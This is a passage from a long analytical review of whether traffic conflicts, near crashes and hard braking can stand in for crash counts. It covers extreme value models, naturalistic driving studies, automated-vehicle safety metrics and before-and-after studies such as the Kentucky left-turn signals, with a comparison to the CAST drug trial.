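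This test was lenient too. The interval for an intersection with one crash a year ran from 0.21 to 2.92, and any single figure between about 1.2 and 1.8 would have fallen inside all five intersections' intervals. The hour-by-hour estimates were off by an average of 0.61 crashes a year, the same as if each intersection had been given the average of the five crash records. Achieving that accuracy without any crash data would still be useful for an intersection that has not been built yet.

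The published formula multiplies R, the probability that one event beyond the threshold is a crash, by the number of observation periods in a year, but leaves out how many such events each period contains, which would make the estimates too low. It also treats every hour of the year as a weekday morning peak, which would make them too high. Because these effects offset each other to some extent, the agreement with crash records may be partly luck.

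Liu and colleagues obtained no usable estimate from a standard simulator whose drivers follow fixed rules. At four intersections the fitted shape parameter was below -1, where the usual fitting method is unreliable, and at the fifth the estimate was zero. Ali, Haque and Mannering (2023) reviewed the field in *Assessing traffic conflict/crash relationships with extreme value theory* and listed the choice of extreme events, sample size, conflict measure and explanatory variables as unsolved problems.

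### Whether crashes lie on the same curve

All of these estimates extend a curve from measured near misses to unmeasured crashes. Farah and Azevedo state that this assumes the process is smooth enough to extrapolate to levels beyond the data. In traffic, this means assuming that a crash is the same kind of event as a near miss, with slightly less time to spare.

The main objection is that in many crashes a driver never reacts. Orsini cites a 1997 study by Ueyama, which found that a significant number of crashes involved no attempt to avoid them. But most short PETs probably come from drivers who can see each other and are judging the gap, so a curve fitted to these PETs may contain no information about how often drivers fail to look.

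In the earlier example, the curve with a shape of -0.20 predicts no crashes. Suppose that in one block out of 10,000, a driver goes through a red light without looking and hits another car. The intersection would then have about 1.8 crashes a year, and the curve could miss all of them even if it fitted the video data perfectly. Eight hours of video would have a 0.3 per cent chance of including one of these blocks, and even 50 days would have only a 15 per cent chance.

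Mixing two processes can also make an intersection look much more dangerous than it is, as happened at site 97903. Traffic there backed up into the intersection at busy times, and slow cars leaving the queue produced many very short PETs. Songchitruksa and Tarko point out that a one-second PET carries much more risk when someone has run a red light than when a car is creeping out of a queue, but their model treated the two alike. The model first predicted 842 crashes in four years. Excluding PETs from the slowest fifth of vehicles and adding explanatory variables lowered the prediction to 387, still 55 times the number police recorded.

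The simulated drivers in Leeds are another hint that near misses and crashes can follow different patterns. They were trained on data with many near misses and few or no crashes. Their near misses gave plausible crash estimates, but their simulated crashes did not. When Liu and colleagues scaled those crashes up to a year, they got zero at some intersections and 47,304 at another. These results come from one simulator, and human drivers may be different.

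The simplest reply to the objection is to let the curve change with the conditions, as Songchitruksa and Tarko did with traffic volume. Later models account for many more conditions. Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, studied 28 sites along one road in Miami, using data recorded by automated vehicles. Their model's parameters vary from site to site and depend on relative speed, distance and braking. The model also includes near misses with kerbs and central reservations, which most earlier models ignored. The review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes related work on six road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

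In Miami, the model's scores for separating risky moments from safe ones ranged from 0.75 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Anis and colleagues define crash risk as the probability that TTC falls below a chosen critical value, so these scores show that the model can predict very close calls, but not that it can predict crashes. Variables such as speed and distance also don't capture whether a driver was looking at the road, unless inattention affects how the car moves.

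Some models use two measures together. A car creeping out of a queue can have a very short PET without ever being on a collision course, so adding TTC helps to distinguish it from a car that has run a red light. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) applies a two-measure model to overtaking, and the most accurate model in Surrey also used two measures. But adding a second measure doesn't make drivers who never react any less rare in the data. Farah and Azevedo also cite Jonasson and Rootzén, who concluded that a general answer to whether near crashes represent crashes may not be very useful, and that researchers should analyse each type of situation separately.

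### Tarko's theory of failures

Tarko later proposed an answer that redefines conflicts. Orsini explains that Tarko regards conflicts as "precursors of crashes and not alternative outcomes". A conflict begins with a failure, such as a driver not noticing that the car ahead has stopped, and it becomes a crash unless somebody corrects the failure in time. *Identification of Failure-Caused Traffic Conflicts in Tracking Systems*, a Purdue dissertation that builds on this theory, treats the probability of a crash after a failure as dependent on the delay in responding.

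This meets the objection directly, because a driver who never reacts is simply a driver with a very long delay. Analysts can measure shorter delays and fit a curve to them. Tarko's theory uses the Lomax distribution, in which the probability that a delay exceeds x seconds is:

(1 + x/θ)^(-k)

Here θ sets the time scale in seconds and k controls how quickly long delays become rare. If θ is 0.5 and k is 4, a delay of more than 1.5 seconds has a probability of (1 + 3)^(-4), or 1 in 256. A distribution like this arises when each driver's chance per second of noticing the danger stays constant over time but differs between drivers. The distribution has no upper limit, so it can't produce the confident predictions of zero crashes that proved wrong in Indiana.

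The theory works only if analysts count genuine failures and exclude cases where people chose to pass close to one another. The dissertation therefore uses a vehicle's acceleration to detect sudden responses, then estimates how much time remained before a potential collision when the evasive manoeuvre ended. It tests this method on SHRP2, a large American study of ordinary drivers in instrumented cars. The expected number of crashes was similar to the number in the study, and the estimate levelled off under stricter definitions of a conflict, as the theory predicts.

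This is the most convincing reply because it gives a reason why near misses and crashes should follow the same curve. It still assumes that the delay of a driver who glanced at a phone comes from the same distribution as the delay of a driver who fell asleep. The SHRP2 result also compares totals, and in Kansas City the total was accurate even though the estimates for individual intersections had large errors.

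### Measurement error and the need for an anchor

Even if crashes lie on the same curve, errors in the video can make their rate impossible to estimate. Cameras and drones can locate a vehicle to within about ten centimetres. But TTC is a gap divided by a difference in speed, and in the closest calls the gap is very small. The position error doesn't shrink with the gap, so the relative error is largest for the closest calls, which matter most for the estimate.

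Qi (2026) proved in *Shape without scale* that if the size and form of such errors are unknown, no amount of data can determine the rate of dangerous events. Enough data can still reveal the shape of the curve near zero. In Indiana the shape was hard to estimate because there was so little data. Longer recording would help with that, but it would not solve the problem Qi identified.

Qi's proof constructs two roads whose TTCs, as recorded on video, have exactly the same distribution. Every true TTC on the second road is three-quarters as long as on the first, but the measuring system stretches it by a third more. In Qi's numerical example, the probability of a true TTC below a fixed danger level is 78 per cent higher on the second road, yet an analyst who sees only the recordings can't tell which road they came from. Qi concludes that the analyst needs an anchor, meaning outside information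 that fixes the scale. Knowing exactly how the measuring system distorts TTC can provide one, under some further conditions.

Crash records can also serve as an anchor, but the method's main attraction is that it doesn't need them. In *A Hybrid Extreme Value Theory Framework for Adaptive Pedestrian Crash Risk Estimation*, Kalantari, Chaudhry and colleagues filmed a crossing in Athens for four hours and fitted four models to the times to collision between pedestrians and vehicles. The crossing had 0.571 recorded pedestrian crashes a year, with a 95% interval of 0.156 to 1.463. The model they considered most reliable gave the same rate and interval to three decimal places.

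The match is too close to be an independent test. Kalantari and colleagues call their estimates "anchor-calibrated", and all four models convert risk into crashes by nearly the same factor. Their preferred model put the risk at 0.021 per interaction. If that were literally the chance of a crash, there would have been dozens of crashes among the 2,844 filmed interactions, so the yearly figure must depend almost entirely on the conversion. The differences between the models are more informative. With the same four hours of video and nearly the same conversion, the models gave estimates from 0.17 to 1.90 crashes a year. This elevenfold range comes almost entirely from the choice of curve.

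## Near crashes recorded by vehicles, from human drivers to automated cars

Naturalistic driving studies fit cameras and sensors to cars that people then drive as usual for months. The equipment can show whether a driver was looking at the road, which a camera above an intersection can't. Intersection cameras also rarely film a crash, so researchers who use them have to compare a few hours of video with years of police records. Naturalistic studies avoid this by recording crashes and near crashes by the same drivers over the same period.

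The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study recorded 100 cars in the Washington, D.C., area for about a year. Each car had radar, instruments that measured its movements, and five cameras, one of them pointed at the driver's face. Software picked out unusual moments, such as braking at 0.6 g or harder, and staff reviewed more than 110,000 of them. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) used the results to test whether near crashes can stand in for crashes.

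In the study, a near crash was a situation in which somebody had to brake, steer or accelerate close to the limits of the vehicle to avoid a crash. A crash was any contact that measurably transferred energy, including hitting a kerb. The study had 69 crashes with complete data and 761 near crashes, or 11 near crashes per crash. But 36 of the crashes were light contacts or tyre strikes that nobody reported. Police recorded only 12 of the crashes, and only five of those injured someone or set off an airbag. That makes about 63 near crashes for each crash police recorded, and about 150 for each of the five most serious.

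The ratio of near crashes to crashes depends heavily on what researchers count. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* lists 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near crashes from 5.5 million trips in SHRP2, the larger study that followed. This is fewer than two near crashes per crash, about a sixth of the earlier study's ratio. Drivers' ability to avoid crashing is very unlikely to have changed that much, so the two studies probably defined these events differently. The National Academies' *Commercial Motor Vehicle Driver Fatigue, Long-Term Health, and Highway Safety* (2016) raises the same problem, with the example of whether a kerb strike should count as a crash.

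### Whether crashes and near crashes share causes

Guo and colleagues set two conditions for a good surrogate. Near crashes should have the same causes as crashes, and the two should rise and fall together across settings. They considered the first condition almost impossible to test directly, because most crashes have several causes. Instead they compared how often contributing factors such as distraction, poor light and heavy traffic appeared in crashes and near crashes.

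Crashes had an average of 2.04 contributing factors and near crashes had 2.14, and no factor appeared only in crashes. The averages differed more for conflicts with a vehicle ahead, where crashes had 2.93 factors and near crashes had 2.27. Guo and colleagues concluded that they had no evidence that crashes and near crashes have different causes. This result is fairly weak, because two events can have the same number of contributing factors but quite different causes.

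Crashes and near crashes differed most in how drivers reacted. Drivers tried to avoid the collision in 95 per cent of near crashes but only 66 per cent of crashes. When the danger was a vehicle ahead, they reacted in all 377 near crashes with a known response, but in only 5 of 14 crashes. Guo and colleagues argue that this difference doesn't make near crashes a worse surrogate for crashes, because the reaction comes after the causes and only determines how the event ends.

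Some of the difference also follows from the definition, because an event with no reaction and no contact is not a near crash. But the argument about causes is hard to accept in full, because a phone can cause a crash by stopping the driver from reacting, and that kind of crash has no matching near crash. Roadside video leaves the same gap, except that here the cameras recorded it.

The two kinds of event also differed in what the driver nearly hit.

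| Conflict with | Crashes | Near crashes | Near crashes per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | 15 | 380 | 25 |
| Vehicle behind | 12 | 70 | 6 |
| Vehicle in the next lane | 1 | 115 | 115 |
| Nothing else, such as running off the road | 24 | 48 | 2 |
| Object in the road | 9 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Parked vehicle | 4 | 5 | 1.3 |
| All others | 4 | 137 | 34 |
| Total | 69 | 761 | 11 |

As in Kansas City, a total count mixes events with very different chances of ending in a crash. Guo and colleagues nonetheless report a strong relationship between crashes and near crashes across driving conditions, with an R² of 0.99 for road surfaces. That R² comes from four points (dry, wet, icy and snowy), and it is high mainly because people do most of their driving on dry roads and so have most of their crashes and near crashes there. But near crashes per crash fell from 13 on dry roads to 7.5 on wet ones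 and 1 on snow.

Their comparison of 234 drivers is more useful. Each additional near crash was associated with a 23 per cent increase in a driver's expected number of crashes. But the model did not adjust for distance driven, and people who drive more should have more near crashes and more crashes.

### The direction of the bias

To estimate how dangerous something like drowsiness is, Guo and colleagues compared how often it appeared in crashes and in about 17,000 randomly chosen six-second clips of ordinary driving. They used the odds ratio:

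odds ratio = (A × D) ÷ (B × C)

The odds ratio is (A × D) ÷ (B × C), where A is the number of crashes in which the factor was present, B is the number in which it was absent, and C and D are the same counts for clips of ordinary driving. Drivers were drowsy in 14 crashes and alert in 55, and drowsy in 599 clips and alert in 16,745. The odds ratio for drowsiness is therefore (14 × 16,745) ÷ (55 × 599), or 7.1, so the odds of a crash were roughly seven times as high when drivers were drowsy.

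Suppose there are λ near crashes for every crash, whether or not the factor is present. Adding the near crashes then multiplies both A and B by 1 + λ, which cancels out of the odds ratio, and the larger sample makes the estimate more precise. But if λ depends on whether the factor is present, the result can be badly wrong. In an invented example from the study, distraction raises the odds of a crash fourfold, but distracted drivers have 1.5 near crashes per crash and other drivers have six. Adding the near crashes lowers the odds ratio to 1.43, which is no longer statistically significant.

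The table gives the real odds ratios, with 95% intervals in brackets. The column for near crashes alone follows from the study's counts.

| Risk factor | Crashes alone | Near crashes alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | 7.1 (3.9 to 12.9) | 4.1 | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.4) |
| Complex distraction, such as dialling a phone | 5.6 (2.2 to 14.0) | 4.2 | 4.3 (3.1 to 5.9) |
| Road not dry | 3.1 (1.8 to 5.3) | 1.4 | 1.6 (1.3 to 1.9) |
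| Bad weather | 1.8 (0.9 to 3.6) | 1.1 | 1.1 (0.9 to 1.4) |
| Not daylight | 1.4 (0.9 to 2.3) | 1.2 | 1.2 (1.0 to 1.4) |

Near-crash data underestimated the risk in all five cases. Guo and colleagues concluded that an estimate combining crashes and near crashes can serve as a lower limit on a factor's risk. With so few crashes, only the difference for road surface is clearly larger than chance would produce. The consistent direction still makes sense, because ice and sleepiness make it harder to recover from a mistake, so more mistakes end in crashes.

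In the same data, near crashes can also overestimate risk. The cars had 41 crashes and 244 near crashes in free-flowing traffic, and 7 crashes and 191 near crashes in denser but stable traffic. Using near crashes in place of crashes would overestimate the risk of the denser traffic, relative to free-flowing traffic, by a factor of about 4.6. Guo and colleagues suggest that drivers pay more attention when traffic is dense. Near crashes therefore seem safe to use as a lower limit on risk for conditions that make recovery harder, but not for conditions that bring cars close together while keeping drivers alert.

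### Knipling's objection

Ronald Knipling, a consultant who studies truck safety, argues in *Naturalistic Driving Events* that this approach is invalid for serious crashes. Crashes that killed or clearly injured someone were 11 per cent of police-reported crashes involving large trucks, but accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of the harm. Naturalistic studies record hardly any of these crashes. They record sudden manoeuvres, and the researchers decide which manoeuvres to include and how sudden they must be. Knipling sees no reason why this mixture of manoeuvres should have the same causes as serious crashes.

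His best evidence concerns fatigue. In one study of instrumented trucks, a sleeping truck driver was the immediate cause of one of 915 events (0.1 per cent), compared with 3.8 per cent of the crashes in a national investigation of serious truck crashes. Truck drivers took no avoiding action in 1.5 per cent of the recorded events and 44 per cent of the serious crashes. In another study, the risk of an event was 1.9 times higher when drivers looked less tired. Someone using these events to set limits on truckers' working hours could conclude that tired drivers are safer.

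Knipling also reanalysed the 100-Car data. He compared how often each of 54 kinds of action, such as another vehicle stopping ahead, triggered crashes and near crashes, and found a correlation of only 0.18. He notes that 54 per cent of the crashes involved no other moving vehicle, compared with 8 per cent of the near crashes. For the comparison of drivers, he wrongly reports a correlation of 0.21, which is the coefficient behind the 23 per cent increase per near crash.

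Knipling and af Wåhlberg extend the argument to minor crashes in *The Heterogeneity Principle*. They cite estimates that drivers were drowsy in 3 per cent of crashes without injury, 8 per cent of injury crashes and 15 per cent of fatal crashes. They also compare the immediate causes of single-vehicle and multi-vehicle crashes in a national study. The two lists of causes had a correlation of -0.35, so a sample with too many crashes of one type would misrepresent the causes of the other.

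One part of this case is weaker than it looks, because near crashes in the 100-Car Study resembled the police-reported crashes in type more than the minor crashes did. Conflicts with a vehicle ahead or behind made up 59 per cent of near crashes and eight of the 12 crashes known to the police. Only two of those 12 involved no other moving vehicle. The study recorded 37 crashes of that kind, and 25 of them were in the lightest category, such as a tyre hitting a kerb. Knipling and af Wåhlberg report a similar pattern in SHRP2, where 54 per cent of the most severe crashes were rear-end collisions, compared with 12 per cent of the minor contacts.

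But twelve crashes are very few, and they provide almost no evidence about deaths. Knipling and af Wåhlberg show that single-vehicle crashes make up a much larger share of fatal crashes than of less severe ones. The objection is strongest for single-vehicle crashes, which often happen on rural roads.

### Replies to the objection

Guo and colleagues recommended using near crashes for specific purposes and in studies too small to have enough crashes, without claiming that the two kinds of event were identical. Knipling agrees with this limited use, and accepts that researchers could use hard braking to study collisions with a vehicle ahead in traffic.

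Bocanegra, Hickman and Hanowski (2016), in *Comparative Analysis of the Large Truck Crash Causation Study and Naturalistic Driving Data*, offer a partial defence, though not in reply to Knipling. They compared about 4,500 events from instrumented trucks with 963 serious truck crashes. They attributed the differences partly to severity and partly to the inclusion of unintended lane departures, and so conceded much of Knipling's point. They also argued that video shows what drivers did more accurately than an investigation after the crash, and if so, some of the mismatch comes from errors in the crash data. They acknowledge that these explanations were subjective. Better accuracy is unlikely to explain the 35-fold difference in sleeping drivers, because video should find more of them than investigators do, but the video data had fewer.

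Another reply is to grade near crashes by severity and use the most severe, which may be the most like crashes. *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* presents a scale for trained staff to apply to the video. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) rated 2,000 near crashes from SHRP2 in this way and compared them with crashes and ordinary driving. It supports using near crashes to study events of moderate and high severity, but leaves the most extreme crashes, which Knipling cares about most, to future research.

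Even the narrower use he accepts has problems. *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* applied two methods based on extreme value theory to the 100-Car data, and both showed a severe discrepancy in events where the instrumented car was closing on the vehicle in front. In this same type of event, drivers had reacted in every near crash but in only about a third of the crashes.

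Researchers can measure how close a car comes to running off the road without relying on sudden manoeuvres. *Extreme Value Analysis* used the time left before a car would run off the edge of the road, measured on 117 trips by 43 drivers along 2.3 miles of a Michigan freeway. The curve fitted to these times implied that a vehicle would leave the road about 12 times a year, while recorded road-departure crashes averaged 1.8 a year. Most cars that leave a wide freeway plausibly don't hit anything, but nobody had counted the departures, so the estimate of 12 could not be checked. This measure would at least pick up a drowsy driver drifting towards the verge, which a count of hard braking would miss.

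### Hard braking in connected cars

Instrumenting cars is expensive, but many ordinary cars and phones already record speed and send it to a company. Researchers can use this data to count hard braking across a whole road network. Hard braking has a much looser definition than a near crash. *Framework for Highway Traffic Profiling using Connected Vehicle Data* (2022) describes Indiana studies that counted any braking above 2.6 m/s², less than half the deceleration needed to flag a clip in the 100-Car Study.

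One of the Indiana studies found a strong correlation between rear-end crashes and hard braking more than 400 feet before the stop line at intersections. Counting only braking that far back leaves out most drivers who are simply stopping at a red light, whose stops did much to spoil the brake-light counts of the 1960s. *Smartphone-based Hard-braking Event Detection at Scale for Road Safety Services* (2022), by Google researchers, trained a model to recognise hard braking from a phone's sensors and also reported a strong correlation between hard braking and crashes.

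The largest test is also Google's. Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, compared hard braking with police-reported crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,000 in Virginia, with ten years of crash records from each state. The braking data came from cars using Android Auto for navigation. They modelled crashes like this:

expected crashes = traffic volume × segment length × years × crash rate

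The first three terms give the total distance driven on the segment, which measures exposure. This controls for exposure much better than most earlier studies did. The crash rate depends on hard braking per mile, the type of road, the number of lanes, whether there is a ramp and how much the road bends.

Hard braking was significantly related to the crash rate in both states, but the coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and only 0.02 in California. If the logarithm is natural, a segment with twice as much hard braking would have a crash rate 17 per cent higher in Virginia and 1.4 per cent higher in California. With ten times as much hard braking, the increases would be 70 per cent and 5 per cent.

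Li and colleagues describe the relationship as strong in both states. That is hard to justify for California, where a sample of 100,000 segments can make a tiny effect statistically significant. In California, having a ramp multiplied a segment's estimated crash rate by 3.5, so an engineer would learn more from a road map than from the braking data. Li and colleagues suggest that traffic conditions, road design and driving habits explain the gap between the states. Whatever the reason, nobody could safely apply the Virginia coefficient to a third state.

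Adjusting for road features may understate how well hard braking predicts crashes. If ramps cause both braking and crashes, the model attributes those crashes to the ramps. Li and colleagues also sorted the segments of each road type into ten groups by braking rate, without adjusting for road features, and average crash rates rose steadily with braking in both states. However, these averages, like those for Washington's priority groups, don't show the differences between individual segments.

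The braking data come from September 2025, and the crash data from the years before. The study therefore shows that roads with a lot of hard braking tend to have had more crashes in earlier years, which could be due entirely to road features that stay the same for years. It does not test whether braking data can warn of a new danger before crashes happen, although early warning is the main attraction of a measure available within weeks.

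### When the driver is a machine

All of these surrogates are based on assumptions about human drivers. Surrogates are even more necessary for automated cars, because a new fleet has no crash history, but researchers have to reconsider every threshold and conversion factor.

TTC is the simplest example. A driver approaching a stopped car at speed *v*, who takes *r* seconds to react and then brakes at a constant rate *a*, can stop in time only if the TTC is at least:

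*r* + *v*/(2*a*)

At 10 m/s with hard braking of 7 m/s², the second term is 0.7 seconds. The minimum TTC is then 2.2 seconds for a person who takes 1.5 seconds to react, and 1.0 second for a machine that takes 0.3 seconds. At a TTC of 1.5 seconds, a person who has only just noticed the stopped car will hit it, while the machine has half a second to spare. A threshold of 1.5 seconds would therefore count as serious many events that were routine for the machine.

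Lowering the threshold would not be enough. An automated car reacts quickly only to things it has detected, and if its software doesn't recognise an object, it may not brake at all. Its crashes could come mostly from such failures, while its low TTCs come from controlled driving in close traffic. Most other drivers are also still human. A person following an automated car needs as long to react as before, so a threshold that suits the car's braking would be too low for the driver behind it.

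Better geometry can make time to collision (TTC) more accurate, but it doesn't remove this problem. Li, Anis and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics*, note that researchers often study automated cars through simulated conflicts because crash data are scarce. They found that the usual calculation of TTC, which treats vehicles as moving along a line, could be wrong by 300 per cent for values above 1.5 seconds and by about 20 per cent for lower values. Lu, He and colleagues (2021), in *Performance evaluation of surrogate measures of safety with naturalistic driving data*, compared six surrogates on recordings of real driving. None did well on all four of the report's criteria, which were accuracy, timeliness, robustness and computing time. TTC was the quickest to calculate but did poorly on timeliness and robustness.

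The best-known surrogate for automated cars was the disengagement, a moment when the safety driver takes over or the system switches itself off. California required companies testing on its roads to report disengagements every year, and journalists used the reports to rank the companies. Baidu, a Chinese technology company, reported one disengagement per 206 miles in 2018 and one per 18,050 miles in 2019. Its 2019 rate put it ahead of Waymo, Google's sister company, which reported one per 13,219 miles.

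The ranking meant very little. Baidu's figure came from six disengagements in 108,300 miles, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one per 8,000 miles to one per 49,000, while Waymo had driven 1.45 million miles. The companies also tested on different streets of their own choosing, so any of them could improve its figure by driving on easier roads. Each company decided for itself which takeovers had been necessary for safety, so one with cautious safety drivers would report more disengagements than one whose drivers waited until the last moment, even if its software was better.

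### Crash records for driverless cars

Waymo now has enough driverless miles to compare its crashes directly with those of human drivers. A 2025 study by Kusano and colleagues at the company, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covered 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious or fatal injury than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance (95% interval 39 to 99 per cent). They had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

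Waymo's employees did the analysis, but the differences are too large for reasonable changes to the human benchmark to reverse. The comparison is most reliable for crashes with injuries, because companies have to report even trivial contacts while human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported. A count of all crashes would therefore make human drivers look safer than they are.

There is not yet enough data to tell whether automated cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. The US had 1.37 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2021, according to NHTSA. At that rate, human drivers would average less than one death in 56.7 million miles. An automated fleet would have to drive about 220 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95 per cent confident that its rate was lower.

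Waymo used surrogates before it had this record. In 2020, Schwall and colleagues at the company reported 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts in 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, mostly with safety drivers on board. The simulations estimated what would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over. Counting simulated contacts is a better surrogate than counting disengagements because it leaves out takeovers that prevented no contact, but the result depends on how the simulated road users behave. In 2021, Scanlon and colleagues, also at Waymo, reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated the company's software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

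The simulations of fatal crashes agreed in direction with the later crash record, but that is a very easy test to pass. Kusano and colleagues compared crashes with crashes and did not test whether simulated contacts, disengagements or low TTCs had predicted them. A proper validation would test whether the software versions or cities with more simulated contacts per mile later had more real crashes per mile. Serious crashes are still too rare in these fleets for that. There may be enough minor contacts, but a surrogate that predicted those would still be open to Knipling's objection that minor crashes have different causes from serious ones.

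## Whether conflicts fall when crashes fall: road treatments and simulated designs

Most of the evidence so far compares one road or driver with another. An engineer who has just changed a junction has a different question, which is whether a fall in conflicts there means that crashes will fall too. A surrogate can rank sites well and still give the wrong answer. The reason lies in Hauer's formula, in which expected crashes equal conflicts multiplied by the crash-to-conflict ratio. Comparing the same junction before and after a change gives:

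crashes after ÷ crashes before = (conflicts after ÷ conflicts before) × (ratio after ÷ ratio before)

If new road markings halve the number of conflicts, but drivers relax and each remaining conflict becomes twice as likely to end in a crash, the number of crashes stays the same. A change can also remove conflicts that hardly ever lead to a crash, as smoothing the traffic flow would have done in Kansas City.

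### Prentice's conditions and the CAST trial

Medical researchers have the same problem, because a trial that counts deaths can take years. Many trials measure something quicker, such as blood pressure. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out when a trial can rely on a surrogate like this. Statisticians usually state his conditions as follows:

- The treatment changes the surrogate.
- The treatment changes the outcome.
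- The surrogate predicts the outcome.
- Patients with the same surrogate value have the same risk of the outcome, whether or not they had the treatment.

The last condition, that the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate, is the hardest to meet. For conflicts, it means the crash-to-conflict ratio must be the same before and after the road changes. Even a strong correlation between sites is evidence only that the surrogate predicts the outcome.

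The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the best-known case of a surrogate that failed. After a heart attack, people whose hearts often produce extra beats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress those beats. CAST enrolled only patients whose extra beats had already been suppressed by a drug. The researchers then randomly assigned 755 of them to encainide or flecainide and 743 to a placebo.

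Echt and colleagues reported the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 patients taking a drug had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 taking the placebo (3.5 per cent). Irregular heartbeats, which doctors had expected the drugs to prevent, killed 43 patients in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group. Extra beats did identify patients at higher risk, but suppressing them with these drugs more than doubled the death rate, which nobody could have learned by measuring extra beats alone.

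### Left-turn signals in Kentucky

The traffic equivalent of CAST is a study that counts both conflicts and crashes before and after a change. Kentucky's highway department came close to such a study in the 1970s, when it added separate left-turn phases to traffic signals, giving drivers turning left a green light while oncoming traffic waits. Zegeer and Deen report that left-turn conflicts in peak hours fell by 81 per cent and left-turn crashes by 85 per cent.

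The two figures support conflict counts less strongly than they seem to, because they come from different places. The department counted conflicts at three intersections and crashes at 24, so nobody can tell whether the intersections with the largest fall in conflicts also had the largest fall in crashes. The test was also easy, because a separate left-turn phase stops left-turning and oncoming drivers from moving at the same time. Almost any measure of how often they meet would have fallen sharply. After the change, the only left-turn conflicts observers saw involved drivers turning on red.

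Agent and Deen (1978), in *Warrants for Left-Turn Signal Phasing*, found that rear-end crashes at the 24 intersections rose by 33 per cent, and that crashes of all types fell by only 15 per cent. The share of crashes that injured somebody fell from 13 to 11 per cent, which, combined with the smaller total, means about 28 per cent fewer injury crashes. The observers had counted only left-turn conflicts, so the 81 per cent drop they recorded did not reflect the extra rear-end crashes and greatly overstated the overall improvement in safety.

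### How much of the fall was chance

Even the 15 per cent may be too high because of regression to the mean. Engineers tend to repair a junction after an unusually bad year, and crashes then fall partly by chance, as collisions with wild animals did in the Utah records.

Regression to the mean can have a large effect. The Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008) gives an example of 84 intersections, each with an expected rate of four crashes a year. The 13 or so with the worst records over three years should have about a third fewer crashes in the next three, even if engineers give them a treatment that does nothing. In Kentucky, crashes dropped to normal levels the following year at sites that had been wrongly identified as hazardous because of random variation.

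The usual correction, called empirical Bayes, combines a site's own count with the average for similar sites:

expected crashes = *w* × average for similar sites + (1 − *w*) × the site's own count

The weight *w* is κ ÷ (κ + average for similar sites), where κ is larger when similar sites differ less in their true crash rates. If those rates hardly differ, an unusually high count at one site is probably bad luck and deserves little weight.

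Agent and Deen's 85 per cent reduction comes from a simple before-and-after comparison of crashes, but their other figures allow a rough check. Left-turn crashes fell by an average of 4.1 per intersection. If that was an 85 per cent drop, the intersections averaged about 4.8 crashes before the change and 0.7 after it, mostly over one-year periods. Streets in Lexington, Kentucky, with left-turn lanes in both directions but no separate left-turn phase averaged 2.1 left-turn crashes a year. The table shows the new signals' effect if the 24 intersections' true crash rate before the change matched their record, equalled the Lexington average, or was halfway between the two.

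| True left-turn crashes a year before the change | Fall in left-turn crashes | Fall in all crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 (the recorded figure) | 85% | 15% |
| 3.45 (halfway) | 79% | 9% |
| 2.1 (the Lexington average) | 66% | 2% |

Some of the 24 intersections may not have resembled those streets, so these limits are rough. They suggest that regression to the mean cannot explain most of the fall in left-turn crashes but could explain nearly all of the fall in total crashes. A second comparison, which doesn't depend on a bad year, gives a similar result. In Lexington, approaches with a separate phase had 0.77 left-turn crashes per million left-turning vehicles, compared with 2.74 on approaches without one. The rate for all crashes was almost identical, at 1.66 per million vehicles for intersections with a separate phase and 1.63 for those without.

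Agent and Deen did try to keep chance out of future choices. They recommended considering a separate phase on an approach with four left-turn crashes in a year, a count that an approach with the average rate of 0.93 a year would reach in only about one year in 67. If engineers chose the sites for their high crash counts, regression to the mean should affect conflict counts much less than crash counts. This is an advantage of using conflicts in before-and-after studies, but it also means that the match between 81 and 85 per cent is partly luck, since only the crash figure is likely to be inflated.

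### Other treatments

Kentucky also tried a system that keeps a signal green for drivers close to a high-speed intersection, so they don't have to decide suddenly whether to stop or run the light. Zegeer and Deen report that conflicts around the amber light fell by 62 per cent at two intersections, while crashes of all types fell by 54 per cent at three. The sites again don't fully match, and with only three intersections, regression to the mean could greatly affect the crash figure.

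In a third Kentucky study, engineers put raised markers on the road at five places where a freeway lane ends. Sudden or unexpected manoeuvres fell by 27 per cent, but drivers braked as often as before. The two surrogates gave different results for the same treatment, and Zegeer and Deen give no crash figures to show which result matched the change in crashes. The department still recommended the markers for other sites.

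A better comparison comes from Penticton, British Columbia, where the city had rebuilt right-turn lanes to give drivers a clearer view of the traffic they were joining. In *A comparison of collision-based and conflict-based safety evaluations* (2013), Sacchi, Sayed and de Leur measured conflicts and crashes at the same intersections and found similar falls in both. Prentice's conditions require this kind of evidence, but the study covers only one treatment in one small city.

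The CAST drugs reduced extra heartbeats but increased deaths. None of these studies found a road treatment that similarly reduced conflicts but increased injuries. This is only mildly reassuring, because researchers have seldom measured both at the same sites, and injury crashes are so rare that a modest increase would be hard to detect. The closest case is the left-turn signals, where conflicts of one type fell by four-fifths while total crashes may hardly have changed.

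### Finding conflicts in simulated traffic

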